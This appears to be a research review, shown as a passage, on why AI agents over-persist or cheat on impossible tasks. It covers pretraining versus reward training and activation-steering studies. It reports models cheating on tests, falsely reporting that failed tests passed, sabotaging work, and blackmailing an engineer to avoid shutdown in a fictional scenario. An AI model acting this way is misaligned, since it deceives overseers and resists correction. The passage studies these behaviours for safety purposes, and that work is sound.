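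Their results suggest that the balance depends on which sources a developer uses. Text from Reddit and from Project Gutenberg, a library of older books, scored high on conflict and on telling events from a character's point of view, while Wikipedia scored low on both. Most passages scored near the bottom of the scale on features concerning characters, even though the researchers deliberately chose a sample with a higher proportion of narrative than the full collection. Much of a model's training text may therefore contain little about how anyone handles a setback. Johnson and colleagues didn't test how these differences affect a model's behaviour.

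A model's predictions depend on context, so an overall count of how often people persist or quit in human text wouldn't be enough to test the imitation account. A coding agent's transcript looks more like a bug report than a children's book. The account would be more convincing if people persisted too long in the kinds of text that most resemble an agent's work.

### Swapping the instruction data

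Even without that measurement, researchers can test whether a model's biases depend more on pretraining or on later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this for instruction tuning, in which a base model learns from examples of requests and good responses.

The researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave them 12 models, and tested these for 32 cognitive biases. Each test compared a neutral question with a version designed to trigger the bias. For instance, a question about how much testing equipment to allocate might follow one about whether the amount should be more than 74%. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with positive scores meaning that the model's answers shifted in the direction that people's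 do.

The models' bias scores grouped more by base model than by instruction data, though models with the same instruction data should have had similar scores if that data caused the biases. Itzhak and colleagues measured the grouping with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when each model is much closer to its own group than to the other. The score was 0.104 for groups based on base model, 0.028 for groups based on instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Even the highest score indicates a lot of overlap, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had trained.

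The table shows average scores for two biases that clearly followed the base model, and for escalation of commitment. Belief bias here means judging a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The framing effect means changing a decision when the same facts are worded differently.

| Base model and instruction data | Belief bias | Framing effect | Escalation of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
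| OLMo-7B, Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-7B, Flan | −0.23 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| T5-11B, Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| T5-11B, Flan | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

These models barely escalated, so the experiment can't show where escalation comes from. They may have escalated so little partly because they were too weak to fully understand the questions, since each got only about half the answers right on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test.

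The belief bias results are also less simple than the table shows. The base models had almost no measurable bias, scoring 0.04 and −0.03, while the developers' own instruction-tuned versions scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that instruction tuning brings out. That fits the imitation account, but the two base models may also just respond differently to the same training. They differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to text.

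The experiment also tests for differences between base models. If nearly all human text taught the same persistence, both base models would learn it, and it wouldn't help separate them into groups. So a bias can come from pretraining without following the pattern that Itzhak and colleagues found.

The study's biggest limitation for agents is that instruction tuning differs from reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning shows a model good answers, while an outcome-only reward strengthens whatever steps led to a success, including repeated attempts. The models in this study answered single questions and had no failed attempts of their own to respond to. Even if their biases survived instruction tuning, many hours of rewarded work might still change them.

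### Naming the experiment

Human text includes descriptions of psychology experiments and their results, so a model could show a human bias just because it recognises the experiment. PsyAgentBench, a set of tests from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, separates recognition from a more general bias. Its creator, Joy Bose, ran each experiment with and without naming it in the prompt, using both the textbook material and an invented equivalent.

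One test copies Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people had to match the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third went along with the group. In the model's version, five scripted participants wrote their answers in a shared transcript. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Conformity is the percentage of wrong group answers that the model went along with. The other two rows show how many percentage points the wording or an earlier investment shifted the model's choices.

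| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 39.2 | 37 |
| Framing | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 | 50 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The model could match the lines correctly, and when it conformed, it sometimes gave the correct length and then wrote that it was following the group. It may have been reproducing what it had read about Asch's participants, or it may have taken the word "conformity" as an instruction. Naming the experiment had almost no effect on two Llama models. But when the prompt also described Llama 3.3 70B as warm and cooperative, it conformed in 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines and 3.8% with invented symbols. This difference looks more like recall of a particular experiment than a general tendency to follow others.

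The sunk cost result counts against a simple version of the imitation account, in which a model reproduces any famous human bias once the prompt mentions it. The model showed a large framing effect when the prompt named it, even though textbook writers describe framing as a mistake, as people writing about sunk costs usually do. The sunk cost result is therefore hard to explain by arguing that naming a bias works as a warning.

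The wording of the sunk cost questions may explain more. They stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model didn't have to estimate p or compare the two options itself. If it chose to abandon the project almost every time, a small effect of past spending would have been hard to detect. But most of Arkes and Blumer's students persisted with the radar-invisible plane under similar conditions, so gpt-oss-120B did differ from people on this kind of question. Bose cites a study of eight other models that also found weak or negligible sunk cost effects.

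We can't tell how an agent will treat its own failing work from its answer to a single question about an imaginary project. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B wrongly continued on about a quarter of impossible tasks, mostly without prolonged effort. It may have learned how to answer questions about sunk costs from textbooks, but learned to behave differently from records of people at work.

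The null result doesn't favour the shared-incentive account either. Rewards for finished code give a model no obvious reason to keep funding an imaginary project, so that account can also explain why there was no effect.

Bose also gave the model an agreeable or a sceptical character, and neither produced a sunk cost effect. But these descriptions had nothing to do with persistence. A more relevant character might have had an effect, as it seemed to when o4-mini played the executive who had long championed a failing division.

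### Changing the stories a model learns from

A more direct test of the imitation account is to change the training text and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different problem. In a fictional scenario, Claude models with access to a company's email sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests its good behaviour partly depended on the Claude character.

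They then had a language model write stories about an AI that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model on these stories and other documents about the constitution, then on ordinary example conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. About 12,000 more stories depicted good "mental health", including setting boundaries and managing self-criticism. Adding them reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

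Examples of good behaviour helped much less when they didn't include good reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations like those in the tests, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the assistant's values, the rate fell to 3%. If this applies to persistence, a story that explains why a character gave up may be more useful than a record that shows only that the character gave up.

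The experiment shows that text without any tool use can change how a model acts when it has tools. It is weaker evidence that ordinary human writing causes persistence. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure persistence, and they used a concentrated set of stories that a model had written for the purpose. They also don't know which features of the stories mattered.

Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Marks and colleagues, found that assistants behaved worse when their pretraining data included more descriptions of harmful AI behaviour, and better when it included more descriptions of benign behaviour. This complicates the imitation account, because an agent could also learn persistence from stories about machines. The Terminator, one of the bad role models that Marks and colleagues mention, is famous for never giving up. An agent that imitated such a character might persist too long without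 sharing people's wish to justify their earlier decisions.

Kutasov and colleagues believe that the blackmail came largely from pretraining and that later training failed to discourage it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, describes a scaled-down version of this later training in which misbehaviour fell slightly. If the rewards in that run had encouraged misbehaviour, it should have increased. But the run focused on alignment data, so it can't rule out an effect from rewards for finishing coding tasks, and those rewards matter most to the shared-incentive explanation.

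The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but only in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. Rewarding only outcomes on hard coding tasks could weaken the effect of stories about stopping at the right time. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

Some researchers think models fall back on what they learned in pretraining when their safety training doesn't cover a situation. Impossible tasks could be one such situation, because rewards based only on outcomes don't correct an agent's behavior on them. But if an agent carries over habits from the hard tasks it solved in training, its persistence on impossible ones could still come mainly from rewards.

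## Does reward training reuse what the model learned from human text?

Rewards and human text may also work together. If so, a model learns many human responses to failure in pretraining, and reinforcement learning strengthens the ones that end in success. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) notes that pretraining text includes people who are crushed by failure, people who are energised by it and people who barely notice it.

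Suppose a base model has failed several times at a coding task. In 60% of its rollouts it writes like someone who gives up and says so, in 30% like a patient engineer, and in 10% like someone desperate to pass. Giving up never earns a reward based only on the outcome. Patient rollouts succeed 20% of the time, and desperate ones succeed 40% of the time because some exploit faulty tests. If developers retrain the model to match only its successful rollouts (a simpler and harsher method than GRPO), the desperate share grows from 10% to 40% after one round and 57% after two. Giving up disappears in the first round. Neither the rewards nor imitation of human text would produce this result alone. Without the rewards, the model would still give up most of the time, and the rewards favour desperation only because it succeeds more often.

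If the combined account is right, the internal patterns that shape an agent's response to failure should already exist in the base model, and later training should change how the model uses them. Rewards that strengthen a human-like response should also strengthen other human traits that were not themselves rewarded.

Jhaveri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and others that fits the second prediction. Models that learned to cheat on their tasks also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour went away. The models learned to cheat from the rewards, but how far the misbehaviour spread seems to have depended on what cheating usually means in human text.

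### How researchers find and steer a direction

To test the first prediction, researchers have to look inside the model. A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it updates at every layer. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, then look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept.

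A common method starts with two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as stories in which work goes badly and stories in which it goes well. The researchers run both sets through the model, average the activations for each, and subtract:

v = mean activation (going badly) − mean activation (going well).

If each token had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 1), so v would point along the first axis. Researchers measure how strongly the direction is present in a new activation by projecting the activation onto it. For (3, 4), the projection is 3.

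Steering changes the activation while the model is writing:

new activation = old activation + α × (length of old activation) × (v rescaled to length 1).

The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so steering with α = −0.25 subtracts 1.25 from the first number and gives (1.75, 4). If the model then behaves differently, the direction can influence the behaviour and isn't just correlated with it. But almost any large change to an activation can disrupt a model, so researchers also need to steer with random or unrelated directions and check that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

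### Desperation and cheating

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion. To get a direction for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations for that emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in neutral text. The directions responded to more than emotional words. For example, activation along the "afraid" direction increased when a user reported taking a more dangerous dose of a painkiller, although only a number in the prompt had changed.

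Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same work, describes a test in which Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The "desperate" direction was weak at first, rose after each failure, and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only because of a pattern in the test data. It fell again once the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, from 5% to 70% according to Jhaveri and colleagues, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated.

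Anthropic reports that the emotion directions come from pretraining and that later training changed how strongly they activate. For example, Claude's later training strengthened "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". We would expect these changes if the combined account is right, but later training includes much more than rewards for finished tasks, so we don't know which part caused them.

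Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, not a lasting mood, so the rise over several failures probably depends on the failures still being visible in the transcript. The steering experiments measured how often Claude cheated, not how long it tried before cheating or giving up.

### When a task is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a direction that represents the state of the work instead of an emotion. They had three models write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano, reviving a sourdough starter and merging code. In the "going badly" stories, fixes broke other things and the remaining work grew. In the "going well" stories, the first or second attempt solved each problem. The researchers told the models not to mention emotions or say how the task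 was going, and none of the stories involved cheating.

As a check, the researchers told each model that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The direction became stronger as N rose, levelling off at around ten failures, but M had no comparable effect.

They then examined 96 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on contradictory tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. The model cheated in 48 of them. Over the ten turns before it cheated, the projection rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In the other runs, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching turns. After the model cheated, the projection fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks. In the runs without cheating, the projection was still 5.6% at the end.

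A high projection did not reliably lead to cheating. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the projection at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was a better warning, but a randomly chosen cheating run had a larger rise than a randomly chosen honest run only 77% of the time.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues next steered the model on one contradictory task, where it normally cheated in 97% of runs. The table shows the cheating rate after they subtracted various directions at the same strength (α = −0.25).

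| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | About 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |
| Task is going badly, emotional part only | 33% |
| Task is going badly, without the emotional part | 70% |

On a second task, adding the "going badly" direction at the same strength raised the share of runs in which the model cheated from 41% to 87%.

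Doubling the amount subtracted eliminated cheating on the first task because the model no longer recognized the test failures that had led it to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after reading that it had failed. It still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts, so testing it only on solvable tasks would have missed the damage.

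### Less cheating, more persistence

In the runs without cheating at the moderate strength in the table, 99% of the model's replies to a rejected fix still pointed out that the tests contradicted each other, but the model kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. When it did cheat at this strength, it did so later, at a median of turn 62 instead of turn 45. Adding the direction instead made the model abandon honest fixes sooner and cheat, though it noticed contradictions just as often.

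Steering therefore replaced cheating with excess persistence. Cheating less is an improvement, but the user still isn't told that the task is impossible. A researcher who used the cheating rate to measure persistence would have concluded that steering made the agent less persistent, when in fact the agent kept trying honestly for longer.

This result also counts against a simple version of the imitation account, in which an agent keeps trying because it imitates a desperate person who can't give up. If that were the cause, subtracting the direction should have made the model stop sooner. In Qwen, the signal that a task is going badly seems to work more like a reason to abandon the current approach, so excess persistence may occur when that signal is too weak.

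The signal doesn't determine what the agent does instead. The agent could learn to cheat from outcome-only rewards. It could also learn this from human text, since Schweitzer and colleagues found that people misreport results when they fall short of a goal. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues warn that rewarding runs in which the pressure builds and the model then cheats could strengthen the connection between pressure and cheating.

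### How much of the effect is emotional?

The last two rows of the table split the direction into a part that a combination of 53 emotion directions can reproduce and a perpendicular remainder. The emotional part accounts for 34% of the direction's squared length, and the remainder accounts for 66%. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 53 random directions would account for only about 1%, so the overlap is substantial even though the stories avoided emotional language. The emotions that match the direction most closely include desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated.

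Subtracting the emotional part alone lowered cheating to 33%, while subtracting the rest alone lowered it to 70%. The researchers had rescaled both parts to the length of the whole direction, so the comparison shows that the emotional part has more effect than the rest at equal length. It doesn't show that emotion caused most of the original drop from 97% to 39%. Before rescaling, the emotional part was 58% (√0.34) as long as the whole direction, so steering with it alone pushed the model about 1.7 times as far along the emotional part as steering with the whole direction did.

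The split may not separate emotion from task state well either. People in stories about desperation are often failing at something, so the emotion directions probably contain some information about failure. The remainder may also contain information unrelated to tasks.

### Weaker results in other models

The evidence is clearest in Qwen and more mixed in Gemma-4-31B. In Gemma, activation along the direction also rose before the model cheated on contradictory coding tasks. Subtracting the direction lowered cheating from 42% to 20%, adding it raised cheating to 56%, and a random direction made no significant difference. But steering had no significant effect in a second test, in which Gemma could copy a competitor's work and the instructions didn't clearly forbid it.

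The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems that came with a forbidden function for looking up the answer. The "going badly" direction was stronger in runs that cheated than in runs that solved the problem, but it was just as strong in runs that failed without cheating. Subtracting it lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. Subtracting one of two random directions lowered cheating further, to 1 run in 146, while tripling the length of the model's output and raising honest solutions to 60%. The drop in cheating was therefore not specific to the "going badly" direction, under a rule the researchers had set in advance.

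Even the Qwen results have important limits. Each steering rate comes from a single task. The effective doses were also about ten times as large as the natural rise before cheating, so ordinary changes along this direction probably explain only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

Jhaveri and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Breaking Bad*, tried to produce a similar state without steering. They gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections of its answers or seven neutral replies, then a chance to misbehave. Misbehaviour rose from 49% after neutral replies to 65% after rejections, almost entirely because the model opened a forbidden answer key more often. Stronger activation along the frustration and desperation directions predicted misbehaviour, but steering towards desperation lowered it by 4 percentage points, about the same as steering in a random direction. The steering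 was weak, so this is only slight evidence that desperation isn't a cause.

The study provides little evidence about persistence because it counted quitting as misbehaviour, along with cheating and false claims of success. An agent that quit more often could therefore have the same overall score as one that refused to quit and cheated.

### An internal estimate of success

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a related direction without using stories about emotions or failing projects. They started with 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, they compared activations before and after the text satisfied it. The resulting direction represents being on the right track.

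In Qwen3-8B, this direction weakened just before the model abandoned a line of reasoning on competition mathematics. Adding it made the model change approach less often and generate more statements that its partial solution would succeed. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. The direction therefore behaves like an internal estimate of p that affects whether the model keeps its current approach. However, these experiments tested changes of approach within one answer, not decisions to abandon a task.

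This agrees with what happened when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted the "going badly" direction. But when they built a value direction for Qwen3.6-27B, it was almost exactly perpendicular to the "going badly" direction, so the two had almost nothing in common. Their value direction may just have worked poorly, since it picked the higher-value of two new examples 71% of the time, compared with at least 95% in the original study. A model may also have several separate signals of how well it is doing.

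Training can shift this estimate. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer one word, such as "grapefruit", over others. After training, the preferred word had the highest value in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When these models had to use their preferred word in function and variable names, they wrote fewer code comments, as Qwen did when steered towards high value. Separately, training on a benchmark's correct answers raised the value of correct answers to new questions from that benchmark, but not to questions from a different benchmark.

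These findings suggest how training on solvable tasks could make an agent overestimate p. The agent might come to represent coding tasks as going well even while its fixes are failing. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this or whether the value direction comes from pretraining.

### Does the direction exist before the training?

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, tested this for a similar direction. They trained models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional meaning. They rewarded the models for reaching one emoji and penalized them for reaching another. They then extracted one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished ones.

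After training, the two directions were almost exactly opposite. The direction for punished moves made words about failure and impossibility more likely and resembled the directions for negative emotions. Steering models with it on tasks unrelated to the maze made them describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and repeatedly change their reasoning. This again suggests that a sense of things going badly makes a model less persistent.

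The same steering worked on models that had never seen the maze. The training therefore seems to have connected the neutral emoji to an existing representation of success and failure, instead of creating a new one. This is some of the best evidence for the combined account. However, the effects largely remained when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with training on examples, so learning from rewards may not be essential.

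In *functional-wellbeing*, Africa is replicating the experiment and reports the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine was 0.15 early in training and −0.86 later. It reached −0.54 in Qwen3-4B but was 0.09 in a Llama model that hadn't learned the maze well. The directions therefore seem to become opposed as a model masters the task, although three models are too few to be sure.

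Two other studies test separately whether a direction exists in a model and whether it affects behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to reason using a stronger model's written reasoning. They extracted a direction from the base model's activations on the sentences just before the reasoning model reconsidered its approach. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it reconsider more often, but adding it to the base model's did not, which suggests that training gave an existing direction a new use.

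Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and both models read text that the reasoning model had written. The direction also appeared in many places where the model didn't reconsider, so it can be only part of the mechanism. The behaviour is almost the opposite of excess persistence, since the model learned to doubt its current approach.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) studied valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is, in OLMo-2-32B at several stages of training. The valence direction was nearly the same in the base model and every later version, but the model began to base choices on it only during preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The next stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, slightly weakened the effect. In this case, training did put an existing representation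 to use, but through preference optimisation rather than rewards for correct results.

### What filtering by outcome leaves behind

Training a model only on honest solutions can also make it cheat more. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. They told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them, and it did this 28% of the time. They then kept only the honest solutions, removed the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on these examples. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before. When they left the instruction in the prompts during training, cheating fell.

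The written reasoning is probably the cause. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. Training on these examples may have made the model think more about passing tests, even when that led it to cheat. Similarly, rewarding only honest, successful runs might still strengthen an unwillingness to give up that appears in their reasoning.

The experiment provides limited evidence about reinforcement learning. It used 146 training examples and an artificial change of prompt, and the researchers doubted that this mechanism explains cheating in leading models. They also didn't train on the solutions alone to test whether the reasoning mattered. Training on the same examples reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. But in every model tested, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it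 in.

### Would any competent agent have these directions?

Any agent that works well over many steps needs some measure of its progress. Chess programs that learned without human examples, for instance, estimate their chance of winning from each position. The stopping rule requires a similar estimate, p. We should therefore expect a competent agent to have an internal signal that responds to repeated failure and affects whether it continues, wherever its persistence comes from. Even if researchers found this signal by using human stories, it need not be an imitation of people.

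The same objection applies to the relief that seems to follow cheating. An ordinary estimate of progress should improve when tests start to pass. If cheating earned a reward, a learner with no knowledge of human emotions could also try honest fixes first, cheat when those failed and then register success.

Finding these directions in base models only partly answers the objection. It shows that pretraining can produce a representation of whether work is going well, but not that pretraining determines how the model responds to it. In both Llama and OLMo, later training determined what the model did with a direction it already had.

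The emotional part of the "going badly" direction is better evidence of a human origin. An estimate of progress doesn't need to resemble shame or desperation, yet the emotional part affected cheating more per unit of length than the rest of the direction did. But emotion and progress may be hard to separate even in people. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a theory by the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, in which emotions signal how fast we are approaching our goals. Frustration indicates that an approach isn't working, and discouragement draws effort away from goals we are unlikely to reach. Any capable agent would need to track its progress, but a model could learn to do so partly from text about these emotions, which would give its progress signal a human form.

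Gemma's behaviour when it could copy a competitor's work might help to distinguish the two possibilities. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that steering had no effect there because the model didn't treat copying as cheating. A direction that represented only progress should make the model more likely to try any alternative when work is going badly, whether or not it breaks a rule. If the direction affects only deliberate rule-breaking, it must represent something more. But most of the runs that copied did so after at most one rejection, so the model had barely failed by then.

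## Which experiments could tell the explanations apart?

Finding a direction inside a model can show how an agent responds to failure, but not where the response came from. Comparing the agent with a person doesn't settle the question either, because the shared-incentive and imitation accounts both predict that they will behave alike.

Human text makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, because many of the people who wrote it were themselves rewarded for outcomes. For example, a contractor who is paid only when she finishes a building may carry on with a bad project for too long and later describe it in a memoir. A model that learns from the memoir can copy her persistence without being rewarded for it. The habit would then have started with her pay and reached the model through imitation.

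Researchers can't separate the two causes by studying released agents, because those agents have typically been trained on ordinary human text and then on tasks that reward results. They need to train agents while varying the text and the rewards independently. This would show which change alters an agent's behaviour, but not why human writing contains this persistence.

### Crossing text with rewards

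The most direct experiment starts with two base models. Researchers train one on ordinary text and the other on the same text, but with stories of people who persist too long either removed or rewritten so that the people stop in time. They make two copies of each model and train them with reinforcement learning. One copy is rewarded only for the outcome, and the other is also rewarded for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. All four agents then attempt the same impossible tasks using the same software.

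Nobody seems to have run this experiment on persistence, so the numbers in the table are invented. The first four columns give the percentage of impossible tasks on which an agent continues instead of reporting failure. The effects are in percentage points.

| Main cause | Ordinary text, outcome-only reward | Ordinary text, reports also pay | Altered text, outcome-only reward | Altered text, reports also pay | Reward effect | Text effect | Interaction |
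|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 60 | 20 | 55 | 15 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Text | 60 | 55 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Rewards strengthen a habit from text | 60 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 35 |
| Text makes reporting learnable | 95 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 22.5 | 22.5 | −35 |

In the first row, paying for reports lowers continuation by 40 points with either text, and altering the text lowers it by 5 points with either reward. The interaction is the reward's effect with ordinary text minus its effect with altered text:

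(60 − 20) − (55 − 15) = 0.

This result would support the agent's side of the shared-incentive account. The second row would support the imitation account.

The other two rows show combined causes. In the third, the choice of reward makes a difference of 40 points with ordinary text but only 5 with altered text. We would expect this if outcome-only rewards strengthen a habit the model learned from stories, because without the stories there is little to strengthen. In the fourth row, a model trained on ordinary text rarely reports failure, so it seldom earns the new reward and learns little from it. The altered text contains more people who stop, so a model trained on it sometimes reports failure, and the reward makes this common. Both rows have the same average effects, so only the interaction between text and reward distinguishes them.

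Whether there appears to be an interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure the reward's effect. Suppose agents continued 60% of the time with the outcome-only reward and 20% without it when the text was ordinary, but 10% and 2% when the text was altered. The reward's effect falls from 40 percentage points to 8, which looks like a large interaction. But the reward multiplies the odds of continuing by 6 with ordinary text and by 5.4 with altered text, which is almost no interaction. Researchers should choose the scale before the experiment and use tasks that keep the rates away from 0% and 100%.

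Besides the four trained agents, the researchers need to test both base models before reinforcement learning. Otherwise, a 40-point difference between the reward schemes could mean that outcome-only training raised the continuation rate from 20% to 60%, or that rewarding reports of failure lowered it from 60% to 20%. Only the first would show that outcome-only rewards teach persistence. The researchers also need to include solvable tasks, because an agent that reports failure on everything would score perfectly on impossible ones.

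### The parts that researchers have run

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, ran a small version of this design on a different behaviour, giving the correct answer to one competition mathematics problem. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give that answer more often, trained another to avoid it, and left a third unchanged. They then applied reinforcement learning with either a sparse reward, given only for the right final answer, or a dense reward, which also gave partial credit for intermediate steps. The table shows how often each version answered correctly.

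| Reinforcement learning | Trained to give the answer | Unchanged | Trained to avoid the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Switching from the sparse to the dense reward added 82 points for the unchanged model and almost nothing for the other two. The effect of the reward therefore depended on what the model already tended to do.

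The same could happen with persistence. A model may report failure so rarely that rewarding those reports has no effect, as Guan and colleagues suggested for number puzzles. Before training, researchers should measure how often each base model reports failure. If a model almost never does, they could give partial credit, such as for correctly naming the test that can't pass. However, Clay and colleagues changed the model's starting tendency with brief extra training, and changing the pretraining text might have a different effect.

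Changing the pretraining text takes a lot of compute. Itzhak and colleagues (2025) called it "costly and unrealistic" to pretrain the same model on different corpora, and instead swapped instruction data between two existing models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) have since varied the pretraining text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, and each training run took about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

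The researchers then asked the base models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of short scenarios, each with one good and one bad option. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
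| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a larger effect than removing discussion of AI, so an experiment on persistence would be more likely to find an effect if it added stories of people stopping in time. But that effect would show only that a concentrated set of new stories could counteract persistence, not that ordinary text had caused it. Removing existing stories of people persisting is a better test of the cause, even if the effect is smaller.

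The differences partly survived later training on example conversations and preferences. When prompted to behave well, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and their models were too weak to work as agents.

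OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) added the missing reinforcement learning. It used some of the same synthetic documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later training in which a model learns from a smaller, selected set of text. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI behaving well, a second copy on 230,000 about AI behaving badly, and a third on neither set. All three copies then had the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

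The copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions like those used by Tice and colleagues, but their average scores on tests of agents did not differ significantly. These tests included impossible coding tasks, such as writing a program that had to run faster than any program could. This experiment is the closest anyone has come to half of the crossed design, and it suggests that reinforcement learning can outweigh what a model learned from stories.

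This study doesn't tell us much about excess persistence. The documents were about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power, and the coding tasks measured cheating, so an agent that kept trying honestly until the end would have looked well behaved. All three copies also had the same reward, so we can't tell what effect the reward had. In conversation, the copies trained on good and bad documents both scored at least as well as the copy trained without documents, so training on the subject may matter more than how the stories end. A study of persistence would need an extra copy trained on documents that describe the same setbacks but not how people responded.

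Researchers would also have to repeat the training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models on documents intended to limit what later reinforcement learning would change. Two models trained on the same amount of this text gave very different results after reinforcement learning, which the paper attributes partly to chance. Suppose identical training runs differ by a standard deviation of 10 points. With one run per combination of text and reward, the text effect would have a standard error of 10 points, too large to detect a 5-point effect. Sixteen independent runs per combination would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, but pretraining 64 separate models would take about 1.3 million chip-hours, based on the compute that Tice and colleagues report. A 35-point interaction would be much easier to detect because four runs per combination would give it a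 standard error of 10 points.

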